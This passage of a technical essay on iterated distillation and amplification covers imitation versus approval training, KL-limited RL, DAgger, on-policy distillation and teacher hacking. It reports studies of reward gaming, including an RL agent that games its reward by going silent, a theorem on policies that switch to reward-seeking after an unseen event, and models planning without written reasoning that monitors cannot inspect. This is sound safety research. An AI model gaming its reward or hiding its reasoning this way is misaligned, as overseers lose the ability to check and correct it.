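These limits have loosened since 2024. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure how much models can do without a written chain of thought (CoT). It reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person typically takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. Early measurements put this horizon at about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models.

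*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (2026) checks that surprising number with newly written questions, which the model can't have seen in training. One asks for a chemical element. To find it, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and pick the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. Replacing "Belgrade" with "the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube" would add a step, and describing the Danube instead of naming it would add another.

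| What the question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% |

According to the post, Astra's limit is roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's is two or three. Both models failed every time at decoding a short message in cipher. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers more than once, but its depth is reportedly within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of the improvement came from using similar depth better, and earlier failures like the one on GSM8K were poor evidence of what a model can do in a single pass. Still, a few steps are a very small part of what a team of agents does in a day.

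Successful compression also creates a safety problem, because the better an imitator trained on answers alone learns, the less written reasoning it leaves to inspect. Redwood Research points out that people and monitoring systems can't easily catch dangerous planning in a model that reasons extensively without writing.

### Learning from a teacher that is far ahead

Training on transcripts avoids some of these problems, but a transcript can also be too advanced for the student. *AgentArk* tested debates among 10 and 20 copies as well as five. A student with 8 billion weights improved modestly as the debates grew, though by less each time, while one with 0.6 billion weights stopped improving with more than five debaters and sometimes got worse. *AgentArk* attributes this to the small student being unable to absorb longer and more varied reasoning.

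The effect looks less serious in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026), which reran earlier experiments where small students learned better from weak teachers than from strong ones. Those experiments had compared students only with each other. When the researchers also compared each student with its own score before training, they found that distillation had made most of the students worse at mathematics, whichever teacher they had. The earlier experiments had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which excluded the strong teacher's extra solutions.

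Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers were far ahead of students, and trained each teacher's students on every problem that teacher solved. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion weights, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, and on 8 of those the smallest students showed signs of learning better from the smaller teacher. Similar signs appeared on only 2 of 10 tasks when they compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. They conclude that the gap is real but usually isn't the main factor. Most results come from single training runs and small test sets, so the per-task counts are rough.

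This is mildly encouraging for IDA because it suggests that a better team will usually still produce a better imitator. But the strong teachers' advantage came mostly from solving more problems, and so supplying more examples, rather than from better reasoning. An imitator can also improve every round while falling further behind its team.

A student can also go wrong by copying a teacher that has information the student lacks. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, used the same 7-billion-weight model as teacher and student, so the two had identical capacity. They collected 800 correct answers that the model wrote unaided and 800 that it wrote after seeing a full solution. The unaided answers were about 12,000 tokens long and contained many words like "wait" and "maybe", while the answers written after seeing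 a solution were about 2,000 tokens long and sounded much more certain.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unaided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training on the second set cut the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by more than half, even though all the training answers were correct. The model had learned to write as though it already knew the solution, and had lost the habit of doubting and checking its own work. But a related method improved scores in chemistry while shortening the answers. Kim and colleagues link the difference to how varied the problems are.

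A team's final report raises the same difficulty. The copy that writes it has read the results of many other copies, so it can state conclusions confidently and briefly. An imitator trained on such reports is given only the original question, so it may learn to sound confident without having the results that would justify it.

### Why the closest imitation can be a failure

If the imitator can't match the team, training will settle on whatever behavior comes closest, which depends on how closeness is measured. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. It would be more useful for the robot to stack them slowly, but according to Christiano,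 under many natural definitions of the best imitation it would knock the blocks over every time.

One of those definitions uses KL divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence measures, in nats, how much evidence an average observation from P gives that it came from P rather than Q. The order of P and Q matters. If P sometimes does something that Q never does, a single observation can prove that it came from P, and the divergence is infinite. If Q does things that P never does, the divergence can still be finite. Christiano doesn't say which order he means, and the example gives different results in each.

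If the robot always fails, KL(robot‖human) = ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, because the person fails 5% of the time. If the robot ever stacks slowly, which the person never does, KL(robot‖human) is infinite. KL(human‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person sometimes stacks quickly and the robot can't.

| What the robot does | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) | Chance that robot and person do the same thing |
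|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 nats | infinite | 5% |
| Stacks slowly half the time, fails half the time | infinite | infinite | 2.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 0% |

The claim that KL divergence favours failure is therefore true of KL(robot‖human). Ordinary imitation training minimises the other order, KL(human‖robot), because the negative log-likelihood of a demonstrator's actions equals that divergence plus a constant. If the robot can never stack quickly, KL(human‖robot) is infinite whatever else the robot does, so it can't be used to rank one robot above another. But a real network never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the robot has a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of stacking quickly by luck and can divide the rest between failing and stacking slowly. The person's record contains failures but no slow successes, so shifting probability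 from stacking slowly to failing lowers the loss, and the ordinary loss also favours failing as often as possible.

Both measures go wrong because they treat a slow success and a collapsed pile as equally different from a quick success. A measure that accounts for how similar outcomes are would give a better answer. The Wasserstein distance, for instance, is the smallest average distance that outcomes must be moved to turn one distribution into another. If a slow success is at distance 1 from a quick one, and a failure is at distance 10 from any success, then always failing scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, while always stacking slowly scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. But someone has to choose these distances, and for written answers to difficult questions, nobody has a formula that determines which departures from the team's answer matter.

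A team could easily produce a record like the person's. Suppose it solves 95% of hard problems with arguments too intricate for the imitator, and writes polished but flawed arguments for the other 5%. The imitator might be able to solve some of the problems by a longer, more tedious method that the team never uses, but copying the team would train it to write the polished but flawed arguments instead.

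Christiano has said that the essay was mostly about imitating teams. A robot might fall short of a person for many reasons, such as too little data or training that got stuck, and better engineering could remove some of them. But in IDA, each round strengthens the team, so if the imitator's size stays the same, the team will eventually do things that no model of that size can do. Enlarging the model delays this, but the next team then consists of copies of the larger model, and ten copies working for an hour still use more computation than one copy answering immediately.

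### The move to approval-based training

Christiano and Ought later moved from imitation towards approval-based training, in which the team rates the model's outputs. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about Christiano's work, gave an account of why, based mostly on emails with Christiano, Hubinger and William Saunders of Ought. By this account, Christiano saw a big problem with imitation once the overseer can do things that the class of models being trained can't, because approximating HCH as closely as possible wouldn't give good results without a rather sophisticated notion of "close".

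With approval, the team supplies that notion by judging each result. If the team rates a quick stack at 1, a slow stack at 0.9 and a collapsed pile at 0, the robot scores highest by stacking slowly, although the person never does so. A robot trained this way still can't stack in 3 seconds, but its training now rewards doing the task as well as it can.

Saunders also favoured approval for a practical reason: it is easier to test with human volunteers, given how large a tree of helpers tasks require and how much access experiments allow to experts who know the whole tree. Even so, he leaned towards using imitation wherever possible. He thought that approval could also be a sound training objective, but he hadn't yet written out the argument, and Dai didn't understand it well. A robot that makes a collapsed pile look stacked to the judge also earns 0.9, and this weakness of approval is what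 made Christiano favour imitation.

Dai proposed keeping imitation but having the team use only methods the model can learn, as a person does when teaching a child. The team might find the right level by trial and error, making its demonstrations harder until the model stops learning well, then going back and trying a different approach. Dai didn't receive a reply to this suggestion.

Kim and colleagues' later results give it some support. When they gave the teacher less information, by removing the detailed reasoning from the solution they showed it, the student lost less of its ability but still performed worse than the original model.

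### Meeting halfway

Christiano had already worked out a version of this idea, which he called meeting halfway. Hugh is the human demonstrator (or a human with AI assistants), Arthur is the learner, and Eva is a model that predicts which of the two made each attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, while Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while still always completing the task.

With the blocks, Eva soon learns that quick stacks come from Hugh and slow ones from Arthur. Hugh therefore starts taking 10 seconds, which gives Arthur a slow success to copy. Because Hugh never knocks the pile over, Eva also learns that failures come from Arthur. No player receives a reward for stacking blocks as such, so the game keeps the safety advantage of imitation.

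The same method can help when the learner is distracted by something it can't imitate. In another of Christiano's examples, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. A classifier may then label whoever collects stars as human, and a learner that chases stars may score badly even if it could have matched the person's points in some other way. If the person inspects the classifier and stops collecting stars, the classifier has to use a different clue.

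The game can end with Eva unable to tell the players apart, with Hugh unable to complete the task while looking like Arthur, or with Arthur unable to look like Hugh. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving, and Arthur learns nothing. In general, Arthur learns to do only what both players can do in ways Eva can't tell apart, which may be much less than either can do alone. Meeting halfway fails on the million squarings if the imitator must answer immediately, because Hugh has no shallow method to demonstrate.

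Hugh also needs to understand what gives him away. Eva might explain her guesses, or Hugh might learn by trial and error, but both become harder as the task becomes more complex. Christiano expected to repeat the process in rounds, as in IDA, but was less certain how often this would work than he was for approval. He noted that researchers already do something similar informally when they act as demonstrators and choose tasks and methods that their systems can learn. When the demonstrator is a team, the imitator learns in each round only the part of the team's ability that it can copy, so capability grows more slowly.

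### Seeking approval while staying close to an imitation

Another compromise is to train the model for high approval but limit how far it may move from an attempted imitation of the team. Developers of language models have long used such a limit, usually as a KL penalty that keeps a model trained by reinforcement learning near the one it started from. Christiano called both this compromise and meeting halfway "tricky but maybe helpful". He worried more that developers have to fix the judge's weaknesses anyway, because a competitive system will search many possible actions for the one the judge rates highest.

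*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how the limit can fail. Imitation training makes KL(τ‖β) small, where τ is the trusted demonstrator and β is the imitation. The limit keeps KL(π‖β) small, where π is the model trained for reward. People need KL(π‖τ) to be small, but even together these two conditions don't guarantee that.

Suppose the demonstrator τ would never send a confidential file to a stranger, and the imitation β gives that action a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation is excellent, with KL(τ‖β) = −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. A model π that sends the file every time has KL(π‖β) = ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, so a limit of 10 nats would allow it. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the demonstrator never sends the file.

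One might hope that a better imitation would make the forbidden action too improbable to matter. The main theorem shows why an ideal one might not. It concerns a Bayesian imitator, ξ, which considers many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, gives each a weight according to how well it fits the evidence, and predicts with the weighted average. Here the hypotheses include every rule that a computer program can express, and simpler programs start with more weight. The argument then runs as follows:

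1. Take any hypothesis that fits the demonstrator's past behaviour, and an event E that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that acts in the same way until E happens and from then on pursues the reward.
3. The evidence can't distinguish the two programs, because E has never happened. The second keeps almost as much weight as the first, with a reduction only for its extra length.
4. When E happens, a model trained for reward can start to follow the second program. The imitator already gave it some weight, so the switch has a limited KL cost, however long the model goes on pursuing the reward.

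In bits, the cost is at most about

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something and U is the reward function. The last term covers the product of v, the level of reward that the model has to exceed, and the probability that ξ gives to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers a small amount of general code. If the extra instructions took 30 bits, ξ would give the switch a weight of about one in a billion, and the model would pay about 21 nats once. (Real instructions would be longer, so 30 bits only illustrates the sum.)

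More demonstrations don't help much. They can show what the demonstrator does in familiar situations, but there will still be simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They assume that ξ can represent the demonstrator, so the result would hold even for an imitator with no capacity gap.

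In the experiment, the language model Mixtral-8x7B and an agent trained by reinforcement learning continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent wrote the teacher's. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, according to an automatic rating from 0 to 1. A hard limit kept the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

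The agent learned to say nothing. Mixtral tends to continue a pattern, so after a few empty turns from the teacher, the student also fell silent, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its KL allowance on the first few empty turns. After that, silence was the probable continuation, so further empty turns added almost no KL divergence. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it switched to silence only some of the time.

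A limit of 10 nats on total divergence lets an agent make certain an event to which the original model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them. When a second language model compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Longer conversations lowered the average divergence per token but didn't weaken the effect, so a limit that looks strict per token can be loose over a long task.

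The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a reward-seeking model can find simple behaviour to which an imitation assigns low probability and which the demonstrators would hardly ever choose. It doesn't show that the best way to earn reward is generally simple, which the theorem also requires. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that is impossible to build. In an online discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one reader likened the result to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a classifier badly wrong. Another doubted that imitation is the weaker guide in new situations, since a model that can generalise from past rewards to a new case can probably also generalise from past behaviour. A third disagreed, because people can approve of a result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it.

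Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference point. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns, rather than an average. If three hypotheses assign probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero to sending the file, the cautious imitator assigns zero, and any finite KL limit then prevents the model from sending it. As long as one of the plausible hypotheses is true, limiting divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the demonstrator.

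The probabilities no longer add up to one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. In IDA it could ask the team, which would mean running the team again. An earlier proof shows that the sum of the cubes of these probabilities of asking stays finite over unlimited time, so requests should become rare. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but they don't endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every possibility that matters.

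## How the imitator drifts into situations it was not trained on

An imitator large enough to do everything the team does can still go wrong, because its own mistakes change the situations it faces next. Suppose a team of agents fixes software bugs, and in every recorded example it soon opens the right file. The imitator learns what to do once that file is open. If it opens the wrong file, it must continue from a situation that none of the examples contain. It is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from the examples. This difference between the situations a model encounters in training and in use is called distribution shift.

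### How a small error rate can grow

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage this drift can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result and build on it. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. Let ε be the imitator's error rate, meaning how often it would choose a different action from the teacher, averaged over the situations that the teacher meets. The argument then runs as follows:

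1. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in the same situations as the teacher. Its chance of making at least one mistake during the task is therefore at most εT.
2. After a mistake, the training places no limit on what the imitator does, so every remaining step might cost 1. The total extra cost is at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the chance of any mistake is at most 1%, but a mistake could ruin up to 100 steps, so the bound on the expected number of ruined steps is 1. If each mistake ruined only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be about εT, or 0.01. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound is 100, and the expected number if each mistake ruined only its own step is about 0.1.

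The quadratic growth can occur, as in an example Ross and colleagues cite, where a learner predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. A wrong output makes all the following ones wrong until another error cancels it. With the same ε and T, their formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes, which is half the bound because the first mistake comes, on average, about halfway through.

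### Labelling the situations the imitator reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting examples in the situations that the imitator itself gets into. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train a first imitator on the records.
2. Let the imitator do the task, mistakes included.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached, and add the answers to the data.
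4. Train a new imitator on all the data so far, and return to step 2.
5. After enough passes, keep the imitator that performs best in a validation test.

In the software example, the data would now include what to do after opening the wrong file.

The guarantee depends on how well the teacher can recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the teacher starts out doing the whole task, and the imitator takes over its steps one at a time. Each handover adds at most u when the two would choose differently, so T handovers add at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the imitator reaches. DAgger finds an imitator that comes within a constant of this bound, with ε as the lowest error rate that any model of its kind could achieve across the situations visited in training.

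If the teacher can close the wrong file and find the right one within three steps, then u is about 3 and uTε is 0.03 instead of 1. If the wrong action deletes the only copy of the file, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary imitation. In tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., and was competitive with the best on handwriting recognition.

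### When longer tasks need not make imitation worse

The classic argument assumes a fixed error rate per step, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task rises with T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) bound that chance directly in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. The log loss described earlier, added up over a run, is the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator assigns to the whole run, so minimising it fits whole runs, not just separate steps. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator is as likely to depart from the teacher at some point in its own runs as in the teacher's, so the teacher's records are enough to estimate how often this will happen.

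For such a teacher, the imitator's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and R is the most reward that a whole run can earn. T doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most about 1.4% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or a million. If only the final result matters, R can stay at 1 however long the task is. If every step earns up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly.

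Foster and colleagues also show that DAgger can't improve on this linear growth in general, even when mistakes are easy to undo. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't make the imitator worse. Results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

These results depend on conditions that a team may not meet. The imitator must use the same weights at every step, as a language model does. If it learned a separate rule for each step, |Π| would grow so quickly with T that the quadratic dependence on T could return, and DAgger would help. The number of demonstrations needed can also grow with T² when the teacher chooses at random and every step earns reward, and querying the teacher during training doesn't remove this worst case. A team of language models is normally random in this way.

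The most demanding condition is that one of the candidate policies matches the teacher exactly, which fails when there is a capacity gap. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow with length again. They measure how far the imitator's runs are from the teacher's using squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the best available model is at distance d and a run has T tokens, ordinary next-token training may produce a model at a distance on the order of dT. For example, if d is 0.0001 and T is 1,000, that distance is on the order of 0.1, about 1,000 times that of the best available model.

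In principle, the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the method that does so is impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that error can grow in proportion to T under any objective that adds up a loss for each step. This includes the objectives used in DAgger-like methods, so corrections from the teacher don't make up for a student that is too limited. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simplified class of language models.

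*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked text and can fill in many positions at once. In the example, every correct text consists entirely of the letter a or entirely of the letter b. When all the letters are masked, each position is equally likely to be a or b. The student learns this perfectly and has zero loss on the situations in its training data. But it fills in positions independently, so if it fills in ten at once, they all match only once in 512 attempts on average. The other attempts produce mixtures of a and b, which never appeared in training. As a result, the student almost never writes a long text correctly.

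### When the imitator treats its own guess as evidence

The imitator can also drift when the teacher knows something that the imitator can't see. A team's report may depend on messages between its copies, and an imitator trained only on the report never sees those messages. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains that such an imitator can wrongly treat its own guess as evidence of what the teacher knew.

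Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The same problem could arise for a team investigating why a website is down. The fault is equally likely to be in the database or the network. One copy runs a test and privately tells the others the result. The team then names the faulty part in its report and repairs it, and the repair always works.

The imitator hasn't seen the test result, so it names the database half the time and the network half the time, which matches the team's record. Suppose it writes "database". If it then reads its own words as though the team had written them, Bayes' rule gives

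P(database at fault | "database") = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The imitator now predicts with certainty that repairing the database will work, although the real chance is still ½. The team's diagnosis was evidence because it depended on the test, but the imitator's was no better than a coin toss. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the imitator's own actions as interventions, so it learns from their results but not from having chosen them. Its predicted probability of success then stays at ½ until the repair succeeds or fails.

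Contrary evidence doesn't always correct the mistake. In another example, there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as the teacher's, the probability that machine 3 is the best *rises* from 20% to 33%:

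(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

If it learns only from the result, the probability falls to about 8%. In one simulation, an imitator making this error chose machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns, although machine 3 won only five times and machine 1 was the best. In a second run it settled on machine 2, and in a third on machine 1. When the imitator learned only from results, it ended up mostly choosing machine 1 in all three runs.

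The training remedy resembles DAgger in that the imitator acts and a teacher who knows the hidden fact shows what it would have done there. The imitator can then learn that its own earlier choices reveal nothing about the hidden fact. But the two methods address different problems. DAgger would have little to correct if the imitator could predict the teacher's actions exactly, while false evidence remains a problem however large the model is and however many records it has. Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this problem out, because they assume that the teacher's choice depends only on what the imitator can also see.

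The problem is small when the task soon reveals what the teacher knew. Including the team's messages in the training data also helps, provided the imitator can find out the same facts for itself. If a message reports a test that the imitator can't run, the imitator may learn to invent a result and then rely on it. Kim and colleagues trained student models on text that similarly depended on hidden information, and the models learned to write as though they already knew the solution.

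### On-policy distillation of language models

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version of on-policy distillation, inspired by DAgger. The teacher reads the student's answer and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token. The student's penalty for a token is

ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.005, the penalty is ln 100, or about 4.6. The average penalty over what the student writes estimates KL(student‖teacher). In Christiano's example of stacking blocks, KL divergence in that order favoured a robot that always knocked the blocks over, so the method doesn't solve the problem of a student that can't match its teacher.

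The method takes relatively little computation because the teacher doesn't have to write anything. Thinking Machines Lab first trained a model with 8 billion weights on 400,000 prompts with ready-made answers, and it scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. Assuming that earlier gains would have continued at the same rate, the company estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach that score. Qwen3's developers had reported a similar reduction. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours.

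Thinking Machines Lab calls this score "unhackable", because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But that probability depends on what the student has already written. In one of the company's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignores the fact that they melt. The teacher penalises the words that begin the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them.

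Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found a more serious case in which the student gets stuck repeating itself. The teacher also gives the repeated words a high probability, so training may fail to discourage the loop. They also found that disagreements between student and teacher varied more widely later in long answers, where the student had had more time to drift.

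Fu and colleagues identified two other problems. Most tokens received a penalty, so the few favourable ones, often filler words, had too much influence. The two models also sometimes divided the same text into different tokens, and the student was then penalised for writing exactly what the teacher would have written. To reduce these problems, they compared the models' probabilities for several tokens that the teacher considered likely at each point, instead of only the token the student had written.

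| Model | Average score on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 36.4 |
| Standard method, ignoring mismatched special tokens | 40.7 |
| Comparison over several likely tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

The teacher was a further-trained version of the student's 7-billion-weight model, so the student could have represented everything the teacher did. Even so, the best method closed only about half the gap. But on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text, standard on-policy distillation raised the student's success rate from 21.9% to 90.6%, and the new method raised it to 95.3%, the same as the teacher.

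Part of the difficulty is that the standard method penalizes each token only for its own disagreement with the teacher, not for where it leads. The student may therefore receive almost no penalty for a plausible first step into a dead end. Penalizing each token for everything that follows would match the full objective more closely, but it makes training much noisier. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case bound on the variance then grows with T⁴ instead of T², where T is the number of tokens in the sequence.

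A student that agrees more with its teacher also doesn't necessarily succeed more often. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compared methods for choosing which of the student's departures from the teacher to correct. The most selective method ended training with the highest success rate, 53.9%, and the lowest agreement with the teacher, 57.3%. But it used about three times as many teacher tokens as the others, so its selectiveness may not have caused the higher success rate.

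*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the student and teacher think in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student, not just a higher score. The first condition is probably easier to meet in IDA, because the teacher is a team of copies of the student's predecessor. The second depends on whether working as a team gives the copies abilities the student lacks.

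### Letting the teacher take over partway

Drift has more time to develop when agents work over many turns. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that repair faults in real software, which can take up to 80 turns. To measure drift, the researchers converted each run's history into a list of numbers and compared the student's histories with the teacher's. The distance between them fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising. Both students in this test had already trained on the teacher's runs.

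To address this drift, the researchers let the student begin the task and had the teacher finish it after a random number of turns between 0 and 30. In one example, the student looked for a fault for 29 turns without finding it, and the teacher then found and fixed it. They kept only the runs whose final repair passed the software's tests, and trained the student only on the teacher's part.

The main student had 32 billion weights, and the teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported software faults.

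| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete teacher runs | 40.0% |

The student trained on takeovers therefore solved 20 more problems than the one trained on a similar number of complete teacher runs. With 500 problems, each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A smaller student also improved, so luck is a less likely explanation.

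When the 32-billion-weight student also trained on its own part of each run, its score dropped to 31.8%, and almost all of the benefit disappeared. Without a filter to remove repetitive runs, the score was 36.4%. Some repetitive runs had eventually passed the tests, so passing did not guarantee that a run was a good example.

Takeovers don't have DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the teacher helps create the situations that follow the switch. But they have a practical advantage: the teacher finishes the task, so developers can check the result.

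### Copying the teacher's flaws

A student can also get closer to its teacher while getting further from what people want. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking, by analogy with models that exploit flaws in a reward. To detect it, they used a third model, an oracle with 3 billion weights, whose answers they defined as correct. In one experiment, a teacher with 800 million weights and a student with 250 million first learned from 25,000 summaries written by the oracle. The student then learned from the teacher's summaries of 200,000 news articles.

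When the student trained on the same fixed set of summaries for 50 passes, it kept getting closer to the teacher, while its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues measured both distances on articles that weren't in the training data, so the student hadn't just memorised its examples. Generating new answers during training, from either the teacher or the student, prevented the rise. More varied prompts or a larger fixed set also reduced it, which led the researchers to conclude that diverse data is the main protection.

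Developers normally have no oracle, so they see only the student's distance from the teacher, which keeps shrinking. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest watching for when this distance departs from the smooth curve it follows early in training. That wouldn't reveal an error the teacher has had all along. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that once a student copies its teacher perfectly, the remaining error is exactly the teacher's own. Developers therefore have to assess the teacher separately. For IDA, they need some way to judge the team's work on tasks where no one knows the right answer.

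### Why corrections are harder to get from a team

On-policy distillation takes little compute when the teacher is a single model, because the model can read an answer and give a probability for every token. A team doesn't directly provide these probabilities, so to find out what it would do after the imitator's 37th step, developers have to give it the unfinished work and run it. Labeling every step of a 100-step task, as DAgger requires, would take 100 team runs. The team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 28.7 hours, so 100 consecutive runs of that length would take about 120 days.

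If the team takes over once in each task, developers need only one team run per task, but the imitator gets fewer corrections. Developers could also have one copy score the imitator's work on the team's behalf, but that copy would need to predict what the team would do, which is what the imitator is still learning. Because team runs take a lot of compute, developers may also be tempted to reuse a fixed set of old ones, and Tiapkin and colleagues found teacher hacking under those conditions.

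An imitator trained only on short final answers has less room to drift because it takes fewer steps. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 puzzles had short answers, so success on them provides little evidence about drift over a long piece of work. Short answers also bring back the limits on computation described in the previous section.

The team's corrections may also be wrong. The bound for DAgger is useful only if the teacher can recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes. The team consists of copies of the previous imitator, which may have learned mostly from work that was going well and never practised questioning a false assumption. If the new imitator hands them a plan based on one, they could accept the assumption and continue the plan competently, just as the teacher in Fu and colleagues' paper continued its student's repetition. The new imitator would then learn the team's mistake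 as a correction, and its copies could carry it into the next round.

A related risk arises in Lauffer and colleagues' method, where the teacher isn't told that another model wrote the earlier steps. A team in that position may mistake the imitator's guess for its own earlier conclusion and assume there was evidence for it. Developers could tell the team where the work came from and have some of its copies check each earlier claim. Every correction would then take more compute, but the team would be less likely to build on a guess.

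### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

Corrections would cost less if the imitator asked for them only when it needed them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this. Michael Cohen's later proposal for a cautious reference point, described in the previous section, uses the same idea. DAgger assumes that the imitator can start the task again after a bad run, but this method covers a single run that never restarts. It works as follows:

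1. Start with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, and give each a weight.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, increase the weight of the models that predicted the action well, and reduce the weight of the others.
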